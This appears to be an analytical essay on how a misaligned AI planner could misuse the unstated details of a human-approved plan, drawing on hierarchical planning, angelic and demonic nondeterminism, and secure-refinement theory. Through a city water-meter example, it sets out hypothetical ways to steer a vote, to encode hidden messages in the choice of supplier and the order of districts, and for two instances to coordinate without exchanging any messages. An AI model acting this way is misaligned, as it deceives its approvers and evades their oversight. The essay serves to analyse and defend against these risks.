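# How a misaligned AI planner can misuse the details of an approved plan

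## What an approved abstract plan leaves open

People who delegate work to an AI system often approve a short list of steps that the system has written, then leave it to work out the many smaller actions those steps require. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of how far users trust such assistants, followed this pattern in its experiment. An agent built on the language model GPT-3.5-turbo drafted a step-by-step plan for an everyday task, such as arranging a trip or making a currency transaction. The user edited the draft, and the agent turned the edited steps into a sequence of actions in a simulated environment.

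Approving only a plan's outline saves effort because the reviewer doesn't have to check the details. But many detailed plans fit the same outline, and some may lead to results the reviewer would have rejected. A system that shares the reviewer's aims can use this freedom to choose whatever works best when it carries out the plan, but a system with its own aims can use it to pursue them while still following every approved step.

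An *abstract plan* is a list of high-level steps that leaves out some details of how to carry them out. The *planner* is the AI system that writes the plan and, in the cases considered here, also chooses those details. The *approver* is the person or system that accepts or rejects the plan. A *refinement* is a more detailed plan or program that satisfies everything the abstract plan requires. A *free choice* is a detail for which any of several options would satisfy the abstract plan. A *misaligned planner* has a goal that differs from the approver's, and it engages in *adversarial refinement* when it makes free choices to serve that goal while still satisfying every approved step. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on reviewing plans, including the open agency model, a proposal to have separate AI systems write, judge and execute plans.

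### A plan to replace water meters

Suppose a city asks an AI planner how to replace its water meters. The planner proposes four steps: pick a supplier that meets the city's technical standard, schedule the districts, write the notices to residents, and report progress every month. The city approves. Sixteen suppliers meet the standard, and crews can visit the city's eight districts in 8 × 7 × ... × 1 = 40,320 orders. The approved plan therefore has 16 × 40,320 = 645,120 possible refinements, not counting different ways to word the notices.

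The approved step "Schedule the districts" permits any order, so the planner can use the order to *steer*, which means using permitted choices to make a preferred outcome more likely. Suppose the city will vote next spring on whether to hand more of its services to the same AI system, and the planner wants the vote to pass. Installing new meters causes a week of disruption, but bills fall some months later. The planner can send crews first to the districts where opinion is evenly split, so that residents there have seen the savings before they vote, and leave the districts with settled opinions until last.

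Sending a signal takes even less. If the planner and an outside reader both number the sixteen qualifying suppliers alphabetically, the public notice of the contract award gives the reader a number from one to sixteen, which is four bits of information. The districts can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so their order could carry about 15.3 bits (log₂ 40,320), a little less than two characters of ordinary computer text. Together, the two choices could carry about 19.3 bits. These figures are upper limits, because a planner that also needs a cheap supplier or a sensible route for the crews has fewer options left for a message.

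Suppose a second *instance*, another running copy of the same AI model, manages the city's inspection rota and picks one district a month for a site visit. The planner publishes its schedule, as any planner would. The second instance reads it and sends the inspectors each month to a district that the crews have not yet reached. Both the schedule and the rota are permissible, and outsiders would find no private messages between the two copies because they never exchange any.

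Nothing in these cases makes such conduct likely. They establish that the wording of the plan allows it.

A bad result under the meter plan could also have more ordinary causes, which call for different remedies. The planner may break a step by buying from a seventeenth supplier whose meters fail the standard. Anyone who compares the purchase with the plan can catch that. Or it may carry out the step incompetently, by choosing a qualifying supplier with a year's backlog or an order of districts that sends the crews back and forth across the river. Such mistakes waste money, but over many plans they should not consistently help or hurt any one party. Adversarial refinement also complies with the plan, and it may look competent. It differs in the planner's reason for the choice, which an outsider can only infer, for instance from choices that keep favouring one result after the ordinary considerations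 have changed.

Courts have had to draw this line for human officials. The House of Lords' *Magill v Porter* (2001) concerned Westminster City Council in London, which had sold some of its vacant homes instead of reletting them since 1972. After the 1986 election cut the ruling party's majority from 26 to 4, the party's leaders set out to sell 250 homes a year in the eight most marginal wards, believing that owner-occupiers were more likely to vote for them. In May 1987 a barrister advised that the council could not lawfully target those wards and had to choose properties for proper reasons across the whole city. The leaders met that evening and kept their original purpose while following the form of the advice, agreeing to sell enough homes across the city to produce the same 250 sales in the marginal wards. The director of housing had estimated that this would take 300 to 350 sales in total.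 According to the Law Gazette, Lord Bingham held that a council acts unlawfully when it uses a public power for a party's electoral advantage.

The parallel is imperfect because the ruling party also controlled the council, and so was on both sides of the approval, but it still helps show how motive can be proved. The judgment quotes memoranda and meeting notes in which the participants had written down their motive. Someone with only a list of the homes sold in each ward across the city would have had a much weaker case.

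### Planning with high-level actions

Researchers in hierarchical planning, the branch of AI that deals with plans at several levels of detail, have worked on outlines and their refinements for decades. Their basic unit is the *high-level action*, a step that stands for many possible sequences of smaller actions. The doctoral thesis *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning* gives delivering a conference talk and typing a paragraph as examples; in each case the agent must eventually settle the details in order to act. Russell (2012), in the keynote lecture *Life*, uses a calculation to show why such units are needed. A person has about 640 muscles, and at ten commands a second to each, a life of a hundred years comes to about 20 trillion actions, so no one can plan at that level. A traveller instead decides to go to San Francisco airport, refines this into walking to the station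 and taking the train, and leaves the footsteps for later.

A planner can safely commit to an outline before working out the rest only if the outline has the *downward refinement property*, meaning that every high-level plan that appears to succeed has at least one detailed refinement that does succeed. Without it, a planner may commit to going by train and discover at the platform that no sequence of actions gets it to the airport. In 1991 Fahiem Bacchus and Qiang Yang called it naive to expect the property to hold in general. Part of the difficulty was that a high-level action can have different effects depending on how the agent carries it out, and the field had no agreed account of what such an action does.

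Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe gave such an account in 2007. They describe a high-level action *h* by its *reachable set* from a starting state *s*. This set, written Reach(*s*, *h*), contains every state in which some refinement of *h*, begun in *s*, can end. The reachable set of a two-step plan contains every state that the second step can reach from any state the first step can reach. A plan counts as a solution if its reachable set contains at least one goal state.

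With this definition, the downward refinement property holds almost automatically. If the reachable set contains a goal state, some refinement ends in that state, so the outline has a working refinement. The converse, known as the *upward refinement property*, also holds. If some detailed refinement reaches a goal state, that state belongs to the reachable set, and the outline counts as a solution. But Russell says in his lecture that the theorem holds only if the statements about what each high-level action can do are true, and he presents writing true statements as the real problem.

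Exact reachable sets are often too complicated to write down, so the theory uses two approximations. An upper description contains every state that the action can reach and may include some that it cannot. A lower description contains only states that the action can reach but may omit some of them. If a plan's upper description contains no goal state, no refinement can reach the goal and the planner drops the plan. If the lower description contains a goal state, some refinement must reach it and the planner can commit to the plan. If only the upper description contains a goal state, the planner has to refine the plan further to find out whether it can reach the goal.

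One of Russell's examples is a mechanical gripper that moves blocks around a small warehouse and can turn around only in the top row. Under the upper description of its "navigate" action, the gripper ends up at its destination, facing either way. The lower description guarantees this only if the destination and the whole top row are free, and otherwise guarantees nothing. Such descriptions greatly reduce the search needed. Planning programs that lacked them had not finished a warehouse problem with a 90-step solution after 10,000 seconds.

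### Whose interest settles the free choices

Marthi, Russell and Wolfe called their semantics *angelic* because it assumes the open details will be "resolved in the planning agent's own best interest". Russell's lecture contrasts this with uncertainty that "an adversary or nature" resolves. The assumption is harmless for a warehouse gripper, whose only goal is the one its engineers gave it. But when one party plans and another approves, there are two interests, and the theory accounts only for the planner's.

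Later work in the same tradition keeps the assumption. *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* (Vega-Brown and Roy, 2018) studies robots that must press switches to open doors on the way to a goal. It treats an abstract step as a set of concrete paths and a refinement as a smaller subset of them, and it values the step by the lowest-cost path it contains. Even its upper bound on cost, which takes the worst case over the robot's possible starting positions, assumes the lowest-cost route from each position. The bound therefore doesn't account for a robot that chooses a longer route.

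The same holds for the more general theory in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024), which links each abstract action to a small program that carries it out. In the paper's running example, an agent takes a shipment from a warehouse to a café. "Take route A" becomes "take any open road to a certain junction, then any open road onward", and "deliver" becomes "unload, then get a signature". If the abstract model is sound, a successful abstract plan guarantees that a successful refinement exists, but not that the agent will choose one.

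Computer scientists who prove programs correct have long needed both points of view. Mamouras (2016), in *Synthesis of Strategies Using the Hoare Logic of Angelic and Demonic Nondeterminism*, calls the party that makes an *angelic choice* "the agent that represents our interests". A *demonic choice* is made by something outside the program's control, such as a user who may be adversarial, and a guarantee about the program must hold whichever option is chosen. In an example from the tutorial *Refinement*, a program sets a number to either 1 or 2, then continues normally if the number is 1 and fails if it is 2. The program counts as failing if the choice is demonic, because the number might be 2, but not if the choice is angelic, because the most suitable option is selected. An angelic choice therefore needs only one good path, while a demonic choice needs every path to be good, as Computer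 Things' *The Angels and Demons of Nondeterminism* (2025) explains in plain language.

Angelic choice assumes that the agent making the choices has an interest in the desired result and chooses intelligently. Both assumptions appear in the abstract of *Implementing angelic nondeterminism*. An incompetent planner does not choose intelligently, but a misaligned planner lacks an interest in the desired result. The more intelligently a misaligned planner chooses, the worse the result is for the approver.

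The supplier step shows how much an approved plan can leave open. Suppose that each of the sixteen suppliers would leave the city in one of three states. Ten lead to state A, in which any qualified firm can service the meters later. Four lead to state B, in which only the original supplier can. Two lead to state C, in which the supplier also sells households' usage data. The city wants only state A.

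The reachable set of "pick a supplier that meets the standard" is {A, B, C}. It contains A, so by the angelic test the step succeeds. This is correct for a capable planner that shares the city's goal, because it will pick one of the ten suppliers that lead to A. A planner that chose at random from the sixteen would reach A with probability 10/16. A planner that wants C will pick one of the two suppliers that lead to C and reach it every time. Having many suppliers that lead to A doesn't protect the city from this planner, because it needs only one that leads to C, even among a thousand.

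An approver who cannot assume a common interest with the planner therefore needs a stricter test. The angelic test requires only that some refinement is good, meaning that Reach(*s*, *h*) contains at least one good state. The stricter test requires that every refinement is acceptable, meaning that every state in Reach(*s*, *h*) is acceptable. The supplier step fails this test, but the city can repair it by also requiring that any qualified firm can service the meters and that usage data stays with the city. The reachable set then shrinks to {A}, ten suppliers remain, and it no longer matters which of them the planner prefers or why. The demonic reading is attractive because a guarantee that covers every option still holds however the options are narrowed down.

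The repair must be worded carefully. If the city bans suppliers only from selling the data, a supplier that gives it away still qualifies. A planner that wanted C may then choose that supplier as the nearest unblocked strategy, the permitted option most like a forbidden one.

The two tests also depend on different approximations. A plan passes the angelic test if its lower description, the list of states the planner can certainly reach, contains a goal state. It passes the stricter test if everything in its upper description, the list of states that might result, is acceptable. Leaving a reachable state out of the upper description is therefore more dangerous under the stricter test. A planner looking for some way to succeed may overlook a plan that would have worked, but an approver may accept a plan that can end in the omitted state.

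Most real plans contain choices of both kinds. In Mamouras's logic, a claim about a program holds if the angel has a strategy that secures the desired result whatever the demon does. Ordinary planning casts the AI system as the angel, and bad weather and late deliveries as the demon. An approver who doubts the planner has to assign the planner's free choices to the demon. This leaves the angel with only the approver's own moves, such as refusing a contract award or halting the work after a worrying monthly report. Back (2010) takes a related approach in *Refinement Calculus as a Theory of Contracts*, treating a program as a contract among several agents. The contract can be analysed from the standpoint of any agent or coalition of agents to see what goals they could achieve while keeping to its terms. Coalitions matter here because the meter plan might be acceptable if the planner acts alone,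 but unacceptable if it works with the instance that runs the inspection rota.

### What the stricter test costs

Planning research has some experience with requiring plans to succeed in every case, because actions in the physical world have uncertain outcomes. A *weak* plan reaches its goal in at least one possible course of events, and a *strong* plan reaches it in all of them. Strong plans may not exist. *The Planning Spectrum* (2011) gives the example of a robot whose task becomes impossible if objects keep slipping from its hand. The field's compromise is the *strong cyclic* plan, in which the robot can always try again, for example by picking up an object it has dropped. *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023) states that this requires an assumption of fairness, which means that the environment behaves in an unknown but random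 way. A slippery object meets that assumption, but a misaligned planner does not, because repeated attempts don't make it any less likely to get the outcome it wants. Strong cyclic planning therefore can't serve as a compromise when the planner is misaligned.

So an approver who insists on the stricter test will reject many plans that would have gone well. "Write the notices" fails because some of the permitted wordings will mislead. The city could approve the text, the supplier and the order of the districts in advance, but each restriction means doing more of the work it meant to delegate. Restrictions also discard knowledge, since the planner may be the only one to have noticed that one district floods every March. The approver can avoid some of this loss by requiring acceptable results rather than ideal ones, so that a plan isn't rejected because it could leave the crews idle for a week.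 Reversible choices may also deserve more tolerance. Vega-Brown and Roy mention an earlier robot planner that settles low-level details arbitrarily, on the assumption that it can undo them. A city can rewrite next month's schedule fairly easily, but a signed supply contract binds it for years.

The test also has to check that the plan is completed. Under the definition of correctness that Mamouras uses, a program that never finishes satisfies its guarantee because it never reaches a bad final state. A planner that kept rescheduling the last district in the meter plan forever would therefore pass.

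The approver must also describe everything that matters, which is harder. Reachable sets consist of states, and a state contains only the facts that someone has chosen to represent. In Russell's lecture, the description of "go to San Francisco airport" includes the possible side effect that the traveller's car is now at the airport too. It does so because the modeller thought of the car. If nobody had, driving and taking the train would have led to the same state in the model, and no test, however strict, could have distinguished them.

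This problem is severe in the district schedule. All 40,320 orders finish with new meters in all eight districts. If the description records only which districts have meters at the end, the reachable set has a single, acceptable member, so the step passes the strictest test. The planner could still use the choice of order to encode a 15-bit message or to try to influence the vote. Monthly reports written in the plan's terms would not help much. Banihashemi and colleagues give conditions under which a monitor can translate every detailed sequence of actions back into one abstract sequence, and they suggest using this to explain an agent's behaviour to a client or manager. In their delivery example, the manager would learn, accurately, that the agent took route A and delivered the shipment, but not which roads it chose.

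The city can prevent steering by adding detail to the description, which is laborious but straightforward. It adds the date on which each district gets its meters and rules out the orders whose effect on the vote it would not accept. Hidden messages are harder to prevent this way, because no single order of the districts is objectionable in itself. Any order could be innocent or a signal, depending on what the planner would have chosen if it had had something else to communicate. Secrecy also depends on which alternatives remain possible, and this is the source of the refinement paradox. As Morgan (2009) explains, a secret that could have had two values stops being a secret once a formally correct refinement leaves it only one.

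## Proofs that a correct refinement can leak a secret

The paradox comes from *stepwise refinement*, a way of building programs. A programmer starts from a short specification of what the program must do and adds detail in stages, proving at each stage that the new version still does everything the previous one had to do. Morgan (2007), in *The Shadow Knows*, calls the process idealised, since requirements in practice are vague and keep changing. The method is attractive because a property proved of the specification doesn't have to be proved again for the finished program, as long as every stage preserves it.

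Many properties survive refinement, but secrecy often doesn't, and Mantel (2001) explains why in *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement*. A system can be described by its traces, the sequences of events it may produce. Refining the system removes some traces and adds none. "No district gets new meters before its residents have had a notice" is a requirement on each trace separately, so if every trace meets it before refinement, every remaining trace still does. Secrecy depends on the whole set, because an outsider who sees only the public events can't tell which private events occurred as long as some other trace has the same public events but different private ones. A refinement may remove that other trace, which can reveal the private events.

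Secrecy here means *noninterference*, which holds when what an outsider observes does not depend on secret data or activity. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave an early exact definition in 1982. It has two users: High, who is cleared to handle secrets, and Low, who is not. *Semantic models for information flow* (Lowe, 2004) restates the definition as a requirement that every operation give Low the same result it would have given if High had done nothing. This definition covers only deterministic systems, which leave no choices open. For programs with open choices, let R(*v*, *h*) be the set of possible final values of the visible data when the program starts with visible data *v* and hidden data *h*. Noninterference then requires that R(*v*, *h*) = R(*v*, *h*′) for any two hidden values *h* and *h*′.

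### Morgan's smallest example

Morgan states the paradox in one line in an earlier version of *The Shadow Knows*. A program has a visible variable *v* and a hidden variable *h*, both with values in a set T. The specification is "choose *v* from T", and one correct refinement is "set *v* to *h*". The value of *h* is in T, so comparing the final value of *v* with the specification would reveal no fault.

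Suppose T contains the digits 0 to 9 and the hidden digit *h* is 7. Under the specification, *v* may end as any digit, whatever *h* is, so R(*v*, *h*) = T and noninterference holds. Under the refinement, R(*v*, *h*) = {*h*}, so an observer who knows the program and sees that *v* is 7 learns that *h* is 7. *Formal approaches to information hiding*, a 2011 thesis, traces the general result to a 1989 paper by Jeremy Jacob.

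In the water-meter plan, T is the list of sixteen suppliers and *v* is the winner. Let *h* be a confidential figure, such as the share of households behind on their bills, rounded into sixteen bands. Then "pick the supplier whose place in the list matches the band" is a correct refinement of "pick a supplier that meets the standard".

Jaeger and Hardin (2009), in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, consider a malicious developer who tries to trap a system "while delivering a mechanically checked proof of compliance". In one example, the specification requires a list of user accounts without fixing its order, and the developer makes the order depend on a confidential value. Every list the program returns is complete and accurate, and the proof succeeds. The district schedule has the same weakness on a larger scale.

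McIver and Morgan, in *A probabilistic approach to information hiding*, hold that this is not really a paradox, because refinement preserves only the properties its definition was designed to preserve, and the traditional definition was designed for correct results. It doesn't preserve speed either, and nobody is surprised when a correct refinement runs slowly. Morgan therefore chooses the properties first and derives the right notion of refinement from them. Jaeger and Hardin add that refinement concerns a program's result, whereas confidentiality concerns how the program arrives at it.

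Bill Roscoe, whose work McIver and Morgan discuss, thought the specification was never secure and the refinement only revealed this. He thought it would take "a high order of sophistry" to call a process secure if it may behave insecurely. Someone who agrees with Morgan will keep the outline and restrict how others may fill it in, while someone who agrees with Roscoe will reject the outline.

### Spies and moles

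Roscoe also distinguished two ways a secret can get out. A *spy* is a Low user who works out what High is doing without High's knowledge. A *mole* is a High user who wants Low to know and passes the information by an agreed code. A spy could use the leak in McIver and Morgan's file-store example. A Low user tries to create a file, the system refuses because the name already exists, and the user learns the name of a secret file without anyone's help.

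A definition that rules out spies may still allow moles. Lowe retells an example from Wittbold and Johnson in which a machine holds an unpredictable bit, the key. High can ask to see the key or enter a bit. When High enters a bit, Low receives 0 if it matches the key and 1 if it doesn't. Either output is possible whatever High entered, so a spy learns nothing, and the machine passes a test called nondeducibility. But High can look at the key first and then choose which output Low receives. For example, if the key is 1 and High wants to send a 0, High enters 1, which matches the key, so Low receives 0. High can repeat this to send a message of any length.

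A misaligned planner is in the mole's position. It has legitimate access to the city's confidential data, it controls things that outsiders can see, and it may want one of them to learn something. It also has an advantage over the moles in these papers, who can only feed inputs to a system somebody else designed, because it fills in the design as well.

Lowe offers a way to separate the choices that a mole can influence from those it can't. Suppose that during the week an insider may or may not file a confidential complaint, and that on Friday the city's website either carries a progress bulletin or doesn't. In one arrangement, the decision about the bulletin is left open until after any complaint. Someone could then make the bulletin appear if and only if there was a complaint, which would tell every visitor to the website whether there was one. In the other arrangement, the decision comes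 on Monday, before anyone can complain. The insider can't influence it, so the bulletin can't reveal whether there was a complaint. Standard models treat the two arrangements as identical because both permit the same combinations of events, but Lowe considers only the second secure.

To tell them apart, he attaches a marker to each way of settling an open choice and assumes that a fixed ranking of the markers decides which option is taken, so the same choice is settled the same way wherever it appears. A leak exists if, under some ranking, High's actions change what Low sees. McIver and Morgan make a similar distinction between two specifications. "Always set *l* to 0, or always set *l* to 1" is secure because the implementer commits to a value regardless of the secret, whereas "Always set *l* to either 0 or 1" is insecure because the implementer may consult the secret each time.

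What the planner knew when it chose the details therefore matters to an approver. If the city has the planner publish the order of the districts before giving it the household data, the order can't reveal that data. It could still reveal anything the planner already knew, including its own intentions. Lowe's ranking represents a chooser who ignores High's secrets, so it doesn't represent a planner that settles every detail itself while knowing those secrets.

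### How much a free choice can carry

McIver and Morgan measure leaks in bits, using Claude Shannon's *entropy*. If a secret's possible values have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ. Entropy is largest when all the values are equally likely. A secret with sixteen equally likely values has an entropy of 4 bits, and one that everyone knows has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(*h* | *l*) is the average uncertainty about the hidden value *h* that remains for someone who sees the visible value *l*.

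The information that escapes when a program runs is the uncertainty before minus the uncertainty after. The *channel capacity* of an operation is the largest amount that can escape:

C = max [ H_before(*h* | *l*) − H_after(*h* | *l*) ]

The maximum covers every probability distribution over the starting values and every way of settling the open choices. An operation is secure only if its capacity is zero.

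Their simplest examples come out as one would expect. "Set *l* to *h*" has capacity log₂|H|, where |H| is the number of possible secrets, since it reveals everything. "Set *l* to the remainder when *h* is divided by 2" reveals one bit. Adding 1 to *h*, and returning to 0 after the highest value, reveals nothing because it only shuffles the secrets. For "choose *l* from L", an open choice among |L| options, the capacity is

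min(log₂|H|, log₂|L|).

The choice can't reveal more than log₂|H| bits because the secret contains no more, and it can't reveal more than log₂|L| because an observer can distinguish only |L| outcomes. A chooser who follows a suitable code reaches the lower of these two limits.

For the meter plan, the formula gives the same figures as the previous section, 4 bits for the choice of supplier and about 15.3 bits for the order of the districts. Together, the contract award and the schedule allow 645,120 combinations, so they could identify any one household in a city of 600,000. If the secret has only two possible values, |H| is 2 and a choice between two suppliers can reveal the whole secret, which is one bit. That bit may matter a great deal if another instance is waiting for a signal to act.

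Because capacity depends on the logarithm of the number of options, banning options reduces it slowly, and halving the number removes only one bit. The earlier repair of the supplier step guaranteed a good result by cutting the list from sixteen to ten, but it lowered the capacity only from 4 bits to 3.3. A step can therefore pass the strict test on results and still be able to leak almost as much as before. Similarly, if the city decides which four districts go first and the planner chooses the order within each half, 24 × 24 = 576 orders remain, which is still 9.2 bits.

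Like the earlier figures, these are upper limits, and they assume a reader who knows the code. McIver and Morgan also say that exact capacities will be very hard to calculate in most realistic cases, so they ask only whether the capacity is zero. For programs without random choices, they prove that it is zero exactly when the program shuffles the hidden values among themselves and the visible values reveal nothing about the result.

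### Leaving nothing open

*Non-interference through Determinism* (Roscoe, Woodcock and Wulf, 1994) defines security so that it survives refinement and software can check it automatically. Lowe explains that the condition requires Low's view of the system to be deterministic. Whatever Low has seen so far, the specification must determine whether each next event can happen. This leaves no open choice for a mole to use or for a later refinement to resolve insecurely, and the capacity is log₂ 1 = 0.

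The condition also rejects systems that leak nothing. Lowe's example is a process that may offer Low either of two events and in which High can do nothing. It fails the condition because the choice of event is left open, even though High cannot influence it. It still fails when run beside an entirely separate High process.

Under this rule the city would have to decide everything outsiders can see. It might award the contract to the lowest bidder, break ties alphabetically, and order the districts by the age of their pipes. These rules are workable, but they leave the planner little to decide and, like any tight restriction, waste its information about the districts.

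Jaeger and Hardin similarly call complete specifications, which fix every output, "an impractical technical solution". Such a specification would remove the hidden channel in their list of accounts, for instance by requiring alphabetical order. But most of the languages they consider can't express the requirement that a specification be complete, and no general procedure can decide whether one is. A specification can also stop being complete when a later stage changes how the program stores its data.

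They describe a more flexible approach, in which the specification lists the data a result may depend on but doesn't fix the result. The city could require the order of the districts to be a function of only pipe age and crew locations. The planner would still choose the function, so the city would want it to do so before seeing anything confidential. But as Jaeger and Hardin point out, a restriction on results doesn't cover how the program behaves while producing them. The planner could follow the rule exactly and still leak a secret by choosing whether to release the schedule on a Tuesday or a Thursday.

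### Refinement that preserves ignorance

Morgan wanted to keep outlines open and forbid only the refinements that reveal more than the outline does. His method adds a third variable, the *shadow*, written *H*. It holds the set of values that the hidden variable *h* might have, as judged by an observer who knows the program and has watched the visible variable throughout. The observer knows little about *h* when the shadow is large, and knows its exact value when the shadow has only one member.

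The table follows the shadow through a short program in a run where *h* happens to be 3.

| Step | Visible *v* | Shadow *H* |
|---|---|---|
| Choose *h* from {0, 1, 2, 3} | unchanged | {0, 1, 2, 3} |
| Set *v* to the remainder of *h* divided by 2 | 1 | {1, 3} |
| Set *v* to 0 | 0 | {1, 3} |
| Choose *h* from {0, 1, 2, 3} again | 0 | {0, 1, 2, 3} |

The observer learns from the second step that *h* is odd. The third step overwrites *v*, but the observer has already seen the 1, so the shadow stays small until a new secret is chosen.

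The observer can also learn from the path a program takes. "Choose *h* from {0, 1}" is a single step and leaves the shadow at {0, 1}. "Either run *set h to 0* or run *set h to 1*" gives *h* the same possible values, but the observer sees which statement ran, so the shadow shrinks to the actual value of *h*.

A refinement is acceptable if each of its possible final states has the same *v* and *h* as one the specification allows, and a shadow at least as large. Suppose an observer starts with the shadow {0, 1}. "Choose *v* from T" leaves the shadow unchanged, but "set *v* to *h*" shrinks it to {*h*}, so the refinement fails. It would be acceptable only if the observer already knew *h*.

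Morgan shows that refinement forces us to assume an observer who forgets nothing. Morgan's example is the program "set *v* to *h*, set *v* to 0, choose *v* from T". The last two steps have the same effect as "choose *v* from T" alone, so the middle step can be removed. One refinement of "choose *v* from T" is "leave *v* as it is", so the last step can be removed too, leaving only "set *v* to *h*". Both changes are ordinary simplifications that involve only visible data, so anyone who wants to keep allowing such simplifications must accept that the original program already leaked *h*. In their slides *A Calculus of Revelations*, Morgan and McIver warn more generally that letting someone refine your code is as bad as facing an adversary with perfect memory who can watch the program run.

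The same slides contain an example closely relevant to plans made in layers. It replaces "do P" with "if *h* is 0, do P; otherwise, do P", which means the same because P happens either way. But P is a procedure that someone will fill in later, perhaps hundreds of pages away, and they may do so differently in each branch. Which version runs then reveals whether *h* is 0. Morgan and McIver therefore ban the replacement from the start. A city might well approve "if many households are in arrears, write to residents; otherwise, write to residents" as clumsy but harmless, and the two letters could turn out quite different.

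A ban on refinements could easily be too strict, since banning all of them would preserve ignorance perfectly. To show that his rules leave enough room, Morgan used them to derive a known protocol, the dining cryptographers. Three cryptographers learn that someone has paid for their dinner. They want to find out whether it was one of them or the US National Security Agency, without exposing a cryptographer who paid. Each pair flips a coin that the third can't see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins he can see differ, and gives the opposite answer if he paid. An odd number of "differ" answers means that one of them paid, but doesn't reveal which one.

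In a variant of the protocol, each cryptographer announces a number instead. He takes the value of one coin (0 or 1), adds 1 if he paid, and subtracts the value of the other. Whether the total of the three numbers is odd or even still gives the right answer, so traditional refinement accepts the variant. But a cryptographer can announce 2 only if he paid, so Morgan's rules reject it.

Morgan's rules have a limit that matters for planners. In his theory "choose *v* from T" is perfectly secure, because the theory assumes that whatever settles the choice while the program runs can't see the secret *h*. In McIver and Morgan's calculation the same statement has a capacity of up to log₂|T| bits, because the chooser can see everything. That calculation applies to a planner with access to the secret, even if the planner makes its choice after the plan is under way. Morgan's rules help an approver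 only if someone applies them to the planner's finished decisions as well as to the outline.

### Adjusting a restriction until it is safe

Mantel's approach starts from restrictions that a designer wants to make anyway. His example has two public events and one private event, which can happen in any order, each at most once. Suppose the public events are the notices to District 1 and District 2, and the private event is a report of faulty meters. The designer decides that District 2's notice may go out only after District 1's notice or after a fault report. This is an ordinary design decision and a correct refinement, but a resident who sees District 2's notice go out before District 1's now knows that someone has reported a fault.

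Mantel defines two operators that adjust the designer's request until secrecy holds again. The first removes everything the designer wanted to remove, and more where necessary. Here it makes District 2's notice wait for District 1's even after a fault report, which is a stricter rule than the designer requested. The second removes at most what the designer asked for. Here it leaves District 2's notice free to go first, which is a looser rule than requested. Both operators stop the order of the notices from depending on the fault report.

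The operators need a proof of secrecy that includes a list of the states that look alike to Low. Mantel proves that if this list is as short as possible, the adjustments are the smallest that suffice. But he gives no method for finding the shortest list, and after one adjustment the list may no longer be the shortest for the next. He still prefers this approach to leaving secrecy until the design is finished, which he thought was the only feasible practice in 2001. He warned that making a system secure at that stage may mean forbidding so much that the system is useless.

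*Formal approaches to information hiding* instead proposes restricting the scheduler, the part of a system that decides which of several waiting processes runs next. This limits the part that settles the open choices rather than the choices themselves.

### Choosing at random

McIver and Morgan note that a random choice can't be refined in the way an open one can. "Set *s* to 1" is a correct refinement of "set *s* to 0 or 1, whichever you like". It is not a correct refinement of "flip a fair coin and set *s* to 0 or 1 accordingly", because the result must then be 0 with probability one half, and "set *s* to 1" never produces a 0. Any correct refinement of a fair coin flip must keep the same odds. So if the city's plan says "choose among the ten suitable suppliers by lot", no correct way of filling it in can make the winner depend on a secret.

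Checking that the planner really drew lots is harder. There is only one contract, and a planner that picked the eleventh supplier on purpose looks the same as one that drew it by lot. Even a long record of evenly distributed results wouldn't show that the draws were fair, because if the secrets are evenly spread, a planner that encodes them will also pick each supplier equally often. To rule out a leak, a checker would need to know whether the choice depends on the secret, which the results alone don't show.

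The city would therefore have to hold the draw itself and refuse requests to draw again, since being able to reject a result would give the planner a choice again. A lottery also makes no use of what the planner knows, so a random order of districts will usually be a poor route for the crews. The city could first ask for a list of good routes and draw from that, but the planner would still control the list, and at least the city would see it.

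### Newer work on secure refinement

Later research has mostly tried to extend these ideas to more realistic systems, which has brought new difficulties. *On Compositional Information Flow Aware Refinement* (2021), by Baumann, Dam and colleagues, treats the abstract model as a statement of which information may flow. A refinement may add new data, and even new ways to observe the system, as long as no observer learns anything that the abstract model would have kept hidden. This approach loses sequential composability, meaning that two acceptable refinements carried out one after the other may not make an acceptable whole. To make the parts fit together, the paper attaches extra conditions to the beginning and end of each one.

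Morgan's work contains a simple example of a step whose safety depends on the other steps. Publishing a secret combined with a random key reveals nothing about the secret as long as the key stays hidden. If the choice of supplier reveals the key and the order of the districts reveals the combination, neither choice alone reveals anything about the secret, but together they reveal it. An approver who reviews the plan one step at a time would approve both choices.

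Refinement also continues after a plan's author has finished. Sison and Murray (2019), in *Verifying that a compiler preserves concurrent value-dependent information-flow security*, point out that a proof about a program's source code does not by itself cover the machine instructions that a compiler produces from it. To close this gap, they needed a notion of refinement considerably more complex than the standard one. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) finds that methods made for programs that run one step at a time can miss leaks when several programs run at once, because they skip intermediate states that another program may see.

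Kammüller, in *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework*, extends the shadow from programs to systems that include people and physical places, using Isabelle, software that checks mathematical proofs. In the paper's example, a public website displays the positions of aircraft. Some locations are secretly critical and aircraft fly around them, so showing a detour on the map would reveal the location. The secure version shows each aircraft on its planned route and keeps the real position in a hidden field. A refinement then adds the aircraft's speed to the display. The website calculates the speed from the real position, so during a detour the speed doesn't match the displayed route, and a viewer can work out which places are critical. A planner that added a column to the monthly report could reveal a secret in the same way.

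Kammüller proves that a refinement is secure if the shadows in the detailed system correspond one to one with those in the outline. The speed display correctly fails this condition. A harmless refinement that adds a second secret, whether the flight itself is critical, also fails, because nothing in the outline corresponds to the new secret. The theorem protects against some leaks but fails to certify some safe designs. Kammüller had to prove one central result on paper because Isabelle's logic could not express its general form. That result is that a shadow which never shrinks is equivalent to noninterference.

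### What plans in plain language lack

All these results start from a precise description that lists the options, marks each piece of data as visible or hidden, and defines what counts as a correct refinement. A plan written in English usually provides none of this. "Write the notices" has no list of permitted wordings, so there is no |L| to put into the formula. The number of permitted wordings is certainly large. A notice with twenty places where either of two synonyms would do has more than a million versions, or 20 bits, which is more than the supplier and the schedule together. Software also can't check whether a given notice is a correct refinement of "write the notices", and two reasonable people may disagree.

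Marking the secrets is no easier. Kammüller's method puts a security label on every component of the system, and the city could do the same for its household data. But a misaligned planner may want to pass on a secret such as its own goal or its readiness to cooperate with another instance, which no approver can label in advance because the city doesn't know it exists. The line between visible and hidden is also uncertain, because outsiders can see a notice's date, length and paragraph order as well as its content.

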